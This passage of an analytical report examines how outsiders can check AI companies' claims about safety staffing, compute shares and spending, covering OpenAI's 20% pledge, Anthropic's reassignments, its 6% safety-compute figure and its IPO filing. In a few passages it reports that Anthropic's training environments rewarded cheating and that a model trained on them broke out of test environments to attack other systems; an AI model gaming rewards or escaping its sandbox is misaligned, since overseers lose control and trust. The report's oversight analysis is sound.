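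Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in April 2024 and was a critic of the company, so his numbers deserve some caution. Goldman names ten people who left, most of the 14 Kokotajlo described, including both heads of the superalignment team. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's safety record without offering a different number. The large drop seems well supported, but the exact figures are one well-informed person's estimate.

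Microsoft had a smaller case of the same problem. It moved members of its Ethics & Society team into product design and user research teams, then closed the rest of the team, which affected seven people. A headline about a dissolved ethics team suggests a bigger loss than seven jobs. But the people who moved may now spend less time on ethics, and a headcount wouldn't show that.

### Counting from the outside

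When a company won't disclose its safety headcount, an analyst has to estimate it. The best-known recent attempt is the Glass.ai count, which Olson (2026) commissioned for her column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Bloomberg published the column on March 18, 2026, and Mint reprinted it under a different title, so a search can turn up what looks like two separate counts.

In that count, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them, and the other three companies had 254 together. Glass.ai defined safety broadly, to include keeping AI in line with human values, keeping AI tools secure and preventing them from sending users into psychosis.

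The firm used broad criteria, partly to give the companies the benefit of the doubt. It looked at people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", from which an outsider can learn very little about what someone works on. It also included temporary fellows and bug-bounty participants. Bug-bounty participants are usually neither full-time nor employees, so they don't belong in a count of full-time staff or a percentage of employees.

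The count will probably miss people who do safety work without mentioning it in public. An engineer who builds monitoring tools may list only "infrastructure" on their profile, and some people have no public profile. Profiles also go out of date. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026, and someone who leaves a job can easily take a month to update LinkedIn.

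If safety staff made up 10% of the four companies' employees, there would be at least 1,100 of them, and Glass.ai would have missed about two out of every three. That is possible under a broad definition of safety, but it would be a very large error. So the column is decent evidence that full-time safety staff are a small minority at these companies. It is much weaker evidence about any one company, where a few dozen wrongly classified people could change the result a lot.

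Even a few people can be influential. Olson mentions that one person was the primary author of Anthropic's "Constitution", the long set of moral guidelines for its Claude models. She also says a core team of about a dozen, out of a workforce of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding.

An analyst can build a second list of names from the safety papers a company published in one year. The list should include each author who was on the company's staff at the time, counted once, and exclude interns and university co-authors. This method catches researchers whose job titles are uninformative but misses people who rarely publish, such as security engineers and the staff who ban abusive accounts.

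Two lists can also suggest how many people are missing from both. Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They tag one catch, release it, and see how many tagged fish turn up in the next. If staff profiles give *n*<sub>1</sub> names, papers give *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* names appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

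Suppose an analyst finds 100 safety staff from profiles and 40 from papers, with 25 on both lists. The lists contain 115 different people, and the formula gives an estimate of 160. The formula assumes that appearing on one list makes a person no more likely to appear on the other. But researchers who publish probably also write fuller profiles, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. The estimate also can't account for people who would never publish. If the analyst has listed capability researchers by mistake, the formula will magnify the error.

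An alternative to checking names is to count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. An AI model classified each one by title as safety, capabilities or something else, and a statistical model then estimated how the safety share changed over time. According to the analysis, the comparison between DeepMind and the other two should be discounted, because listing a paper in an index is different from writing a company blog post.

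Counting publications can also misrepresent a company's safety headcount, because a note by one person counts as much as a paper by thirty. If the company stops publishing capability research to keep it from rivals, the safety share of its publications will rise even though nobody has changed jobs.

Job advertisements can help with vague titles, since an advertisement for a "member of technical staff" usually describes the team and its work. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) used open positions to infer what the companies intended to build and sell, and reported a fast increase in jobs that involve bringing products to market. But an advertisement describes a job the company hopes to fill, so vacancies shouldn't be included in a count of current staff.

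All these counts depend heavily on the definition of safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a count of the whole field, lists only 15 technical FTE at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. Analysts should not average a narrow count like that with Glass.ai's broad one, because the result would not match any definition of safety that people use.

### Asking the company to explain the gap

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the count was too low but gave little detail. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety, and Google DeepMind said it had an "extensive team" contributing across the company. xAI didn't respond. Nobody can check these replies without figures. Anthropic could have said the same thing whether its true number was 160 or 600.

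Olson goes a little too far in suggesting that the lack of numbers may mean safety isn't the priority the companies claim. As she says herself, AI companies also refuse to share details of how they develop their models and what data they train them on, so their silence about staff fits a general habit of secrecy. They might also worry that rivals would try to hire the people they list, or that critics would attack whatever definition of safety work they chose.

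Still, the companies have payroll records and organization charts, and the outside analysts don't. Anthropic's objection contains a workable definition of safety staff as people "whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI". Analysts could ask a company how many employees fit that description on a particular date, which teams they belong to, how many FTE everyone else adds, and whether the total includes contractors and fellows. If a company won't name its staff, it could at least say which kinds of work the outside count missed.

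In February 2026, Elon Musk said that safety was everyone's job at xAI. Taken literally, this would make every employee safety staff, and an outsider could not tell from the claim whether anyone did safety work.

The phrase can describe a real practice. In some factories, any worker who sees a defect can stop the production line, and managers can say how often that happened last month. To test the claim at an AI company, an analyst could ask what safety tasks an ordinary engineer has, how long they take, whether they affect promotion, and who can delay a launch. The total amount of safety work might still be small. If each of 1,000 employees spent 2% of their time on safety, the total would be 20 FTE, and each employee would count as 0.02 FTE, far below the 0.1 FTE at which the OECD manual recommends a second look.

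Anthropic's claim that safety is embedded in its key teams is narrower than Musk's, and some evidence now supports it. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that some of its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which its models learn by trial and error, rewarded cheating. In April 2026 the company froze changes to the environments for about a month and asked the people who had built them to test and fix them. Each repaired environment then had to pass a new review before Anthropic could use it in training.

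A search for safety titles would probably miss most of the people who built those environments, so they are a good example of the people Anthropic says the Glass.ai count left out. The same post also shows a weakness of embedded safety work. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Spreading a safety task across many people doesn't ensure that they do it well, and it makes their time on it harder to count.

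Microsoft also embeds safety work in its divisions, but its arrangement is easier to check because each division has a designated lead and the company publishes how many reviews it carries out. If xAI published similar information, Musk's claim would deserve more weight. Until then, the most reasonable approach is to count only the xAI staff whose safety work an analyst can identify.

### When a company moves staff to safety

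Reassignments can raise a safety headcount quickly, and Anthropic has announced several. In the August post, it said it had redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that some researchers had rotated from training models to safeguards and security.

The date of a headcount figure also matters. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported in the present tense that Anthropic "is seconding 150 product engineers" to focus primarily on security, but Anthropic had described a temporary effort that began in April. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer. So most of the 150 engineers had probably returned to product work, or were free to, before the public heard about the move.

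A temporary move is best measured in person-years. If 150 people worked on the project full time for two to three months, they contributed between 25 and 38 person-years of work. That's a serious effort, but much less than the 150 person-years that 150 permanent safety staff would contribute each year.

There is fairly good evidence that the engineers' work did change. Anthropic's product teams paused most new features, and an analyst should look for this kind of matching drop in other work. The company also listed results, such as cutting the number of accounts with standing access to model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. All of this is Anthropic's own account, but customers could check part of it because they would have noticed if new features kept arriving.

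Anthropic gave only a combined figure of 150 for security, reliability and privacy, so an analyst cannot properly estimate how much of that work was safety. Protecting model weights from theft reduces the risk that someone runs a powerful model without safeguards, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. Privacy work protects customers and satisfies the law, and reliability work may be ordinary uptime engineering. Without a split among the three, the 150 should go on its own line.

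Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the next announcement in an essay on November 30, 2026. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams that train its models and run them for users. More than 100 others, including some senior technical team leaders, were now moving to the same areas.

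This looks more like safety work than the April effort did, because the list includes alignment, monitoring and safeguards but not general reliability. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the delay substantial, given how close together the leading companies are. A company that only wanted a better safety figure could have renamed some teams without delaying training.

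Job applicants and legislators read these announcements, and now investors do too. Anthropic had gone public on November 19, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A one-day rise can have many causes, and it doesn't show that the move was insincere.

These figures can't be added together to get the company's safety headcount. The 119 in Glass.ai's count, the 150 engineers and the 100 additional staff total 369, almost as many as Glass.ai found at all four companies. Most of the 150 had probably returned to other work. Some people in the later moves may have been among the 119 or the 150, and the "dozens" may include researchers who rotated in the spring. The "more than 100" were also still moving.

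An analyst comparing the work before and after the November reassignments would need a list of the old and new roles, with names removed if necessary. Project records from a few months later would show what people actually worked on.

The hardest people to classify will probably be those who came from reinforcement learning. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its training environments as part of its alignment work, so someone who used to build those environments could now be fixing them under a "safety" heading. In the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its environments. These ranged from tasks that rewarded cheating to tasks that were broken, and repairing a broken task mainly makes training work better.

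Removing opportunities to cheat is easier to justify as safety work. Anthropic deliberately trained one model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In cybersecurity simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and no other model Anthropic ran through the same simulations misbehaved as much. An engineer who does both kinds of repair should count partly toward the safety headcount.

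The other check is whether these people stay in safety and whether Anthropic refills their old jobs. The training delay may have freed some of them to move, and they could return to their old teams when training starts in January. If they stay and Anthropic hires replacements, its safety headcount would really have grown, but as many people as before would be making its models more capable.

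## Checking compute pledges and compute shares

Staff who move to safety need computing power. To test an idea on a large model, an alignment researcher has to train or run it on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. A company can therefore report its safety headcount accurately and still give those staff too few GPUs. Compute figures can reveal such a shortage, but companies usually give them as percentages, and a percentage of compute can mean many different things.

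To check one, an outsider needs to know:

1. The denominator, which might be all of the company's compute, only the part it uses for R&D, or only what it had on some past date.
2. The period, and for a pledge, how much the company owes by when.
3. The recipient, whether one named team or anyone in the company who does safety work.
4. The uses that qualify as safety, and how the company counts work that also makes its models more capable.
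5. Who does the measuring, and whether anyone outside the company sees the records.

OpenAI made the best-known compute pledge in AI safety without settling most of these.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI founded its superalignment team on July 5, 2023. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than humans to follow human intent.

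The 20% is fairly clearly a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by that day, not of what it went on to buy. But a company can "secure" chips by signing a contract for delivery years later, and OpenAI didn't say whether such contracts counted. The period runs to July 2027, but OpenAI gave no schedule. It also didn't say who would measure the 20% or whether it would publish the result.

The wording leaves unclear whether the compute was meant for the new team alone or for other teams too. OpenAI opened by saying it was starting a new team and dedicating the 20% "to this effort", which could easily be read as giving the compute to that team. Further down, it called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. The purpose was narrower than safety in general, since OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make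 models like ChatGPT safer and to limit misuse, bias and disinformation.

People began dropping the words "to date" from OpenAI's pledge almost at once. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a fifth of a growing total. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, also shortened the pledge. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes his post that "20% of compute is not a small amount". Leike knew the full wording because he and Sutskever wrote the announcement, but anyone who saw only his post had no reason to suspect that the pledge was for a fixed amount.

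OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Days later, the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. They said the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

According to these sources, the team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published some research, though one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. A source also said there had never been a clear way to calculate the 20%. The figure might have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth.

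Some of these claims are better supported than others. The sources were anonymous because, they said, they feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares. Some may also have resented the team's closure. They disagreed about timing. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, while one said the team had been short of compute from the start. Leike wrote under his own name when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which confirms a shortage but not a percentage. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

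OpenAI responded that summer in a letter to US senators who had asked whether it would honor the pledge. It wrote that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It also said that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not one specific team, and that OpenAI was still upholding it. Altman made the same point publicly.

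OpenAI is partly right, because it said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. Critics therefore overstate the pledge if they claim OpenAI promised the whole 20% to one team. But two other terms changed between the announcement and the letter. "Superintelligence alignment" became "AI safety", which could include the work on ChatGPT that OpenAI had described separately. "The next four years" became "a multi-year period", which has no end date.

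The wider purpose matters more because OpenAI was already doing some of that other safety work when it made the pledge. If existing work counts, the company could have met part of its promise without giving any project more compute. The change also suited its new priorities. After Leike's criticism, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described an approach to safety that relied heavily on rigorous testing of models under development. Such testing is easy to defend as safety work, but much of it is only distantly related to the problem for which OpenAI had promised the compute.

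### What 20% could amount to

Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute in the year of its pledge, then 300, 900 and 2,700 units in the next three years, for a total of 4,000. If "secured to date" means the first year's 100 units, 20% of that is 20 units. These invented numbers show how much the interpretations differ.

| What the company provides | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of 4,000 |
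|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 units in all, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

The figure in the bottom row is 40 times the one in the top row. All the rows except the bottom one fit what OpenAI wrote. The bottom row fits only the shortened versions that other people read.

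The answer is 20 units or 80, depending on whether "compute" means machine time or machines. If the company sets aside a fifth of its first-year chips for alignment researchers for four years, the researchers get 20 units a year, or 80 in total. If it spreads a fifth of one year's machine time over four years, they get 20 units in total. Contracts for future chips would raise the amount. A company that had already signed for 1,000 of the 4,000 units would owe 200, or 5% of the total.

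On the table's even schedule, the company keeps its promise even though alignment gets 5% of its compute in the first year and never comes near 20%. If Fortune's unnamed sources are right, the team did not get 20 units a year or a fifth of each year's compute. But their accounts can't rule out the weaker interpretations of the pledge, in which OpenAI owed little or nothing in the first ten months. They also can't show how much compute other teams spent on the same problem.

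Fast growth makes the weak interpretations very easy to satisfy. In the example, a company that had provided nothing for three years could deliver all 20 units in the fourth with 0.7% of that year's compute. OpenAI's real growth rate is uncertain, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the company used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share a year earlier. It also says that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. An amount of compute fixed in July 2023 is therefore a shrinking share of what OpenAI has.

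Outsiders can't be sure that OpenAI broke the pledge, because the four years have not ended and the company may be counting work they can't see. The pledge is also not evidence that a fifth of OpenAI's compute goes to safety. OpenAI could settle most of the argument by publishing how much compute it had secured on July 5, 2023, and how much it has since used on superintelligence alignment. The 2023 number is now so old that rivals could learn little from it, so secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding it than it was.

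### A week of compute at Anthropic

A measurement of compute already used avoids many of these problems because it is closer to a disbursement than a pledge. Anthropic published one on September 17, 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post proposed that AI companies track how much of their R&D is done by AI, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. It also included a snapshot of Anthropic's own numbers.

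Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety work in a sample week in July, according to Aditya Soni of Reuters. Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it had classed compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives the dates as July 13 to 20 and lists alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluation as examples of safety work.

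That is far more than OpenAI provided with its pledge. The number has a denominator, a time period and a rule for mixed work, and it doesn't depend on which team did the work. It still needs to be interpreted with some care.

One week is a small sample, because a company's research compute rises or falls sharply when a large training run starts or ends. Suppose an AI developer uses 100 units of research compute in an ordinary week, 6 of them for safety. A training run using 40 units finishes, and the company uses those chips to serve customers. Safety now gets 6 units out of 60, or 10%, though the safety researchers have the same machines as before. If a new run then adds 90 units, their share drops to 4%.

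Anthropic's plans could produce a jump of this kind. Postponing the first stage of training its next model from November to January may have reduced its total research compute for those weeks, which would raise the safety share even if the safety teams received no extra compute. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow down.

There is no sign that Anthropic picked a flattering week, and a company trying to impress people would be unlikely to choose one with a share of 6%. But Anthropic intends to publish these measures regularly, and the temptation to pick flattering weeks will grow if people start to rank companies by them. Anthropic could not pick the weeks if it published every week's share or let an outsider select weeks at random.

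The rule for mixed work probably makes the estimate too low, by an amount that depends on the size of each category. Suppose that out of 100 units of research compute, 4 serve only safety, 2 serve mainly safety, 5 serve safety and capability equally, and 89 serve mainly or only capability. If Anthropic counts the "mainly safety" work in full, its rule gives 6%. Adding half of the equal work would raise that to 8.5%, and adding all of it would raise it to 11%. Counting only the pure safety work would give 4%.

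*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) gives a good argument for being this strict. It proposes a definition for policies that would limit the compute companies spend on improving capabilities. The definition errs toward counting harmless work as capability work rather than missing real capability work, because companies could redescribe their projects to avoid a limit. Anthropic's rule errs in the same direction, which makes the 6% figure hard to dismiss as inflated, though the total amount of useful safety work is probably higher.

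The rule also depends heavily on a fine judgment. A project that helps safety and capability equally counts as capability, but one that helps safety slightly more may count entirely as safety. Evaluations are especially hard to classify because they include both safety work, such as testing whether a new model can help build a weapon, and what is mostly product research, such as testing whether it writes better code than a rival's model. An analyst would want to know how Anthropic separated the two, and how much compute went to projects that were close calls.

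Compute is also a poor measure of some safety research because that research depends more on human expertise than on machines, a point Anthropic itself makes, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Someone who spends a month reading records of an agent's behavior may use less compute than a colleague does in an hour of training. So 6% of research compute doesn't imply that 6% of researchers work on safety, and an analyst can't use it to correct the Glass.ai headcount.

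Anthropic chose the categories, sorted the work and published the result itself. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor these metrics, but the public may not see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing a number that other companies have kept private. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research center at Georgetown University, outsiders' knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

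### How the 6% changed in the news

Reporters soon gave Anthropic's figure other meanings. In the Bloomberg story *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" went toward "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

Dropping the word "research" from "6% of research compute" makes the safety effort look larger. If a company uses 60% of its compute for research and the rest to serve customers, 6% of research compute is 3.6% of the total. Anthropic's real split may be quite different, so 3.6% is not an estimate of its share.

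The term "safety monitoring" makes the work look narrower. Anthropic runs automated monitors that screen its AI agents' actions, which is different from alignment or interpretability research. The distinction affects what a rising share would mean. A company that runs twice as many agents needs roughly twice as much monitoring, so if monitoring were the main use of safety compute, that compute would grow with the number of agents without improving the supervision of each one.

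The 12% figure caused more confusion because sources disagree about what it measures. Soni describes it as safety's share of the compute used for research carried out by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and *אנתרופיק מציגה*, a report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, describe it the same way. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, published on October 25, presents 12% as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research, whether or not that research was about safety.

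| Report | What the 6% is a share of | What the 12% means |
|---|---|---|
| Soni | Compute for AI research | Safety's share of research done by AI |
| Business Today | Compute for AI R&D | Safety's share of AI-driven R&D |
| Mint | Compute for AI R&D | Safety's share of AI-driven R&D |
| Globes | Compute for AI R&D | Safety's share of AI-driven R&D |
| Ghaffary | "Computing resources" | Top of a range that depends on the type of research |
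| EconoTimes | Compute for AI R&D | AI-driven R&D's share of all AI R&D |

Reuters' version is better supported. News reports can share an error because reporters copy one another, but these don't look like simple copies. Mint and Globes give the exact dates, which Soni leaves out, and Business Today adds Anthropic's caveat about human expertise. Only EconoTimes gives a different version, and it published more than five weeks after the others. This evidence favors the common reading but doesn't prove it, so an analyst who wants to use the 12% in a calculation should take its definition from Anthropic's post.

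If the common reading is right, the two percentages together say something about how Anthropic does research. Let *f* be the fraction of research compute that goes to AI-driven research, and *r* be safety's share of the remainder. Then

$$0.12f + r(1-f) = 0.06$$

If AI-driven research used a quarter of the compute, safety's share of the rest was 4%. If it used half, the rest included no safety work. So, allowing for rounding, AI-driven research can't have used much more than half of Anthropic's research compute that week.

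The higher safety share in AI-driven research would be mildly encouraging. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) ask in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* whether automation will speed up capabilities more than safety, and it would be a bad sign if a company gave its AI systems only capability research to do. But a compute share measures only an input to research, so it doesn't show how much anyone learned.

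Adding the percentages to get 18% would be wrong because the 12% describes part of the same research compute. Writing them as a range of "6% to 12%" would also be misleading, since Anthropic wasn't expressing uncertainty about a single quantity.

### When a company says it has shifted compute

Executives sometimes give a compute figure in an interview without explaining how it was calculated. For example, a hypothetical company might use 1,000 units of compute a year, including 600 for research, with 30 of those going to safety. Its head of research tells a journalist, "We've shifted 8% of our compute to safety."

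She might mean that safety now gets 8% of research compute, or 48 units. If she means that safety got an extra 8% of research compute on top of what it already had, the total is 78 units. If the 8% is a share of all compute, the two totals are 80 and 110 units. The highest estimate is more than twice the lowest, and the same headline could probably describe any of them.

The shift could also be brief. A company that pauses a training run after an accident might lend the idle chips to its safety teams for six weeks. At a rate of 80 extra units a year, that adds only about 9 units. The journalist could ask how many units the safety teams used in the month before the change and the month after, and when the company expects to reverse it.

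It also matters where the compute came from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time, but taking it from customers causes no delay.

Safety's share of research compute rises by nearly the same amount whether the added safety compute is taken from capability research or from serving customers. Suppose the invented company doubles its safety compute from 30 units to 60. If the extra 30 units come from capability research, safety's share rises from 5% to 10%. If they come from serving customers, the company does as much capability research as before, but total research compute grows to 630 units and safety's share still rises to 9.5%.

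An increase in safety compute can still be real if the compute was taken from customers. Under Gan's baseline assumptions, a full-speed race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and early safety work using compute taken from customers cuts that to 51%. The best rule he tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than one more percentage point. The model assumes a starting level of risk, so these results don't measure how dangerous AI is. They suggest that an analyst should record where the compute came from without assuming that only one source counts.

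Gan also finds little downside to promising a constant share of compute before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless the safety work also advances capability. That exception is large in practice, because much work advances both safety and capability.

The AI Futures Project, a research group, has proposed minimum compute shares for safety research and for customers. A legal minimum could increase real safety work, but it would also give companies an incentive to relabel other work as safety. Under China's InnoCom program, firms just short of a threshold relabeled other costs as R&D. A company at 9% with a 10% minimum would have a similar reason to count more of its evaluation budget as safety research.

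### What a checkable compute record would contain

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to make compute shares auditable. Each company would keep a database of everything it runs, measured in GPU-hours. Each entry would record details such as the type of work, the user, the kind of chip and the model. The company would sort the entries into capability work and other work and publish the totals, and auditors would check them.

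The database covers all compute, which is important because nobody can tell what a company left out of the denominator if it reports only its safety projects. When the company has to account for every chip, omitting a training run leaves a gap between the logged hours and the hours the chips could have run.

GPU-hours need adjusting for chip speed, because a new chip can do much more in an hour than an old one. Suppose safety researchers get 20 of a company's 100 GPU-hours, but on old chips, while everyone else uses chips four times as fast. The safety share is 20% by hours but only 5.9% when weighted by speed (20 / (20 + 80 × 4)). A company could therefore keep a promise of "20% of our GPUs" while providing less than a third of the computing power people expected.

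Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their system would withstand a determined attempt to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. That would be accurate enough for their main purpose, verifying a large shift away from capability research. In their example, capability research falls from 66% to 20% of a company's compute.

This method may be too coarse for checking safety work. If the error is six percentage points of total compute, it is at least as large as Anthropic's whole safety share, which was 6% of research compute and so at most 6% of total compute. An auditor could confirm that the company had slowed down and still be unable to tell whether its safety compute had doubled or disappeared. To check a share that small, the auditor would need to see an entry for each safety project, with its GPU-hours and a short description,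 and test the larger projects individually for relabeling.

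## Checking spending claims against accounts, disclosure rules and outside evaluators

An AI company's accounts record what it paid for compute and staff, but they rarely separate safety from other research. They can still show the most the company could have spent on safety. A company also has much more to lose from a false figure in a document written for investors than from one in a blog post.

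Most spending claims start as announcements, so it helps to know what happens between the announcement and the payment.

### Following a pledge to the payment

Someone checking a pledge needs answers to these questions:

1. How many years does the sum cover, and is it a minimum or a maximum?
2. Will recipients get cash, or credits for the company's own products?
3. Is the money new, or was it already in the budget?
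4. Who has received a payment, and how much?

AI companies routinely settle such details when they buy chips. Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share offering on October 26, 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the terms of its main supply contracts. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. It has also agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion into 2029. Either side can cancel the SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, so Anthropic could end up paying only a small part of that amount.

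Long contracts also make the total look much larger than any one year's bill. Anthropic's commitments came to about $895.4 billion in the amended filing of November 2, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). About $69.8 billion of that, or just under 8%, falls due in the twelve months after September, according to *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (CNN Chile, 2026). A $1 billion safety pledge with the same schedule would pay out about $78 million in its first year.

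Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) describes a smaller Anthropic pledge of $200 million to work with governments on studying how AI changes economies and societies. Spread over five years, that would be $40 million a year. Anthropic also says it already maintains an index of how people use Claude across the economy and employs researchers who build economic models. If their salaries count toward the $200 million, part of the pledge pays for work that was already under way. Studying job losses also isn't safety research in the narrow sense, though a funder with a broad definition might include it.

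Credits are harder to value than cash. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. At that rate, $100 million in free Claude credits, valued at list price, would cost Anthropic about $15 million to provide. The company could reply that it has more demand than chips, so every free query displaces a paying one and the credits cost it nearly the full $100 million. Both valuations are reasonable, but researchers can't pay salaries with credits. It is best to record credits separately from cash, along with how many were used before they expired.

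An expense in the accounts doesn't prove that anyone received money, either. Rijo reports that Anthropic recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for its donation matching program in the third quarter of 2026. A non-cash charge is a cost that a company books without paying out cash for it in that period. The charge covers donations in general and doesn't show which causes benefited or when, so it doesn't support the claim that Anthropic gave $2 billion to AI safety.

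The best evidence of a payment usually comes from the recipient. Universities announce grants, and governments publish contracts. Private foundations in the United States also list the grants they paid in their public tax returns, but a company that gives money directly doesn't have to file such a list, so the analyst may have to ask the recipients.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus doesn't seem to include a safety budget, even though a prospectus has to describe a company's costs in some detail. Reuters saw a draft before the public filing, and The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports from its account that Anthropic had not disclosed how much it spent on safety research. In the draft, Anthropic also described the returns on its safety investments as unclear and acknowledged that safety research competes with model development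 for compute, money and skilled researchers.

The public version divides Anthropic's spending by business function. Tom's Hardware describes the three main costs as running Claude for paying customers, R&D, and sales and marketing. Alignment researchers' salaries and GPUs presumably fall under R&D, along with those of the people training the next model. Automated filters that check customers' requests could well fall under the cost of serving customers. Even a reader with the full totals couldn't add up the safety spending, because it is probably spread over at least two lines.

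The staff figures are a little more useful. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up about 170% from roughly 1,960 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The Glass.ai count of 119 safety staff, published in March 2026, is 2.2% of the September 2026 workforce and 6.1% of the September 2025 workforce. The March workforce was somewhere between the two, so dividing 119 by 5,300 understates Anthropic's safety share.

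Commentators disagree about how Anthropic's S-1 treats safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose", which refers to developing AI for humanity's benefit. It also quotes the disclaimer "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, has nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company and plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

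Mowshowitz's reading is a useful warning about incentives. A company has reason to make its safety effort look large when recruiting safety researchers, but may prefer to make it look affordable when selling shares. An analyst shouldn't assume that what the company tells investors is neutral just because lawyers checked it.

Some of what Anthropic gives up for safety would never appear as spending. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. The cost of that delay is revenue the company earns later or not at all.

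Banning customers can also have a safety cost that appears in a company's accounts only as lower sales, not as a safety expense. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. If it had caught them all immediately, it would have lost that income. Only part of the loss would be a cost of safety, since some of the customers broke commercial terms, but that part could still be large compared with what Anthropic spends on safety compute.

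### A ceiling in dollars

Multiplying the cost of compute in Anthropic's accounts by the share of its research compute that went to safety gives a rough upper limit on that amount. The company has said that this share was about 6% in a week of July 2026.

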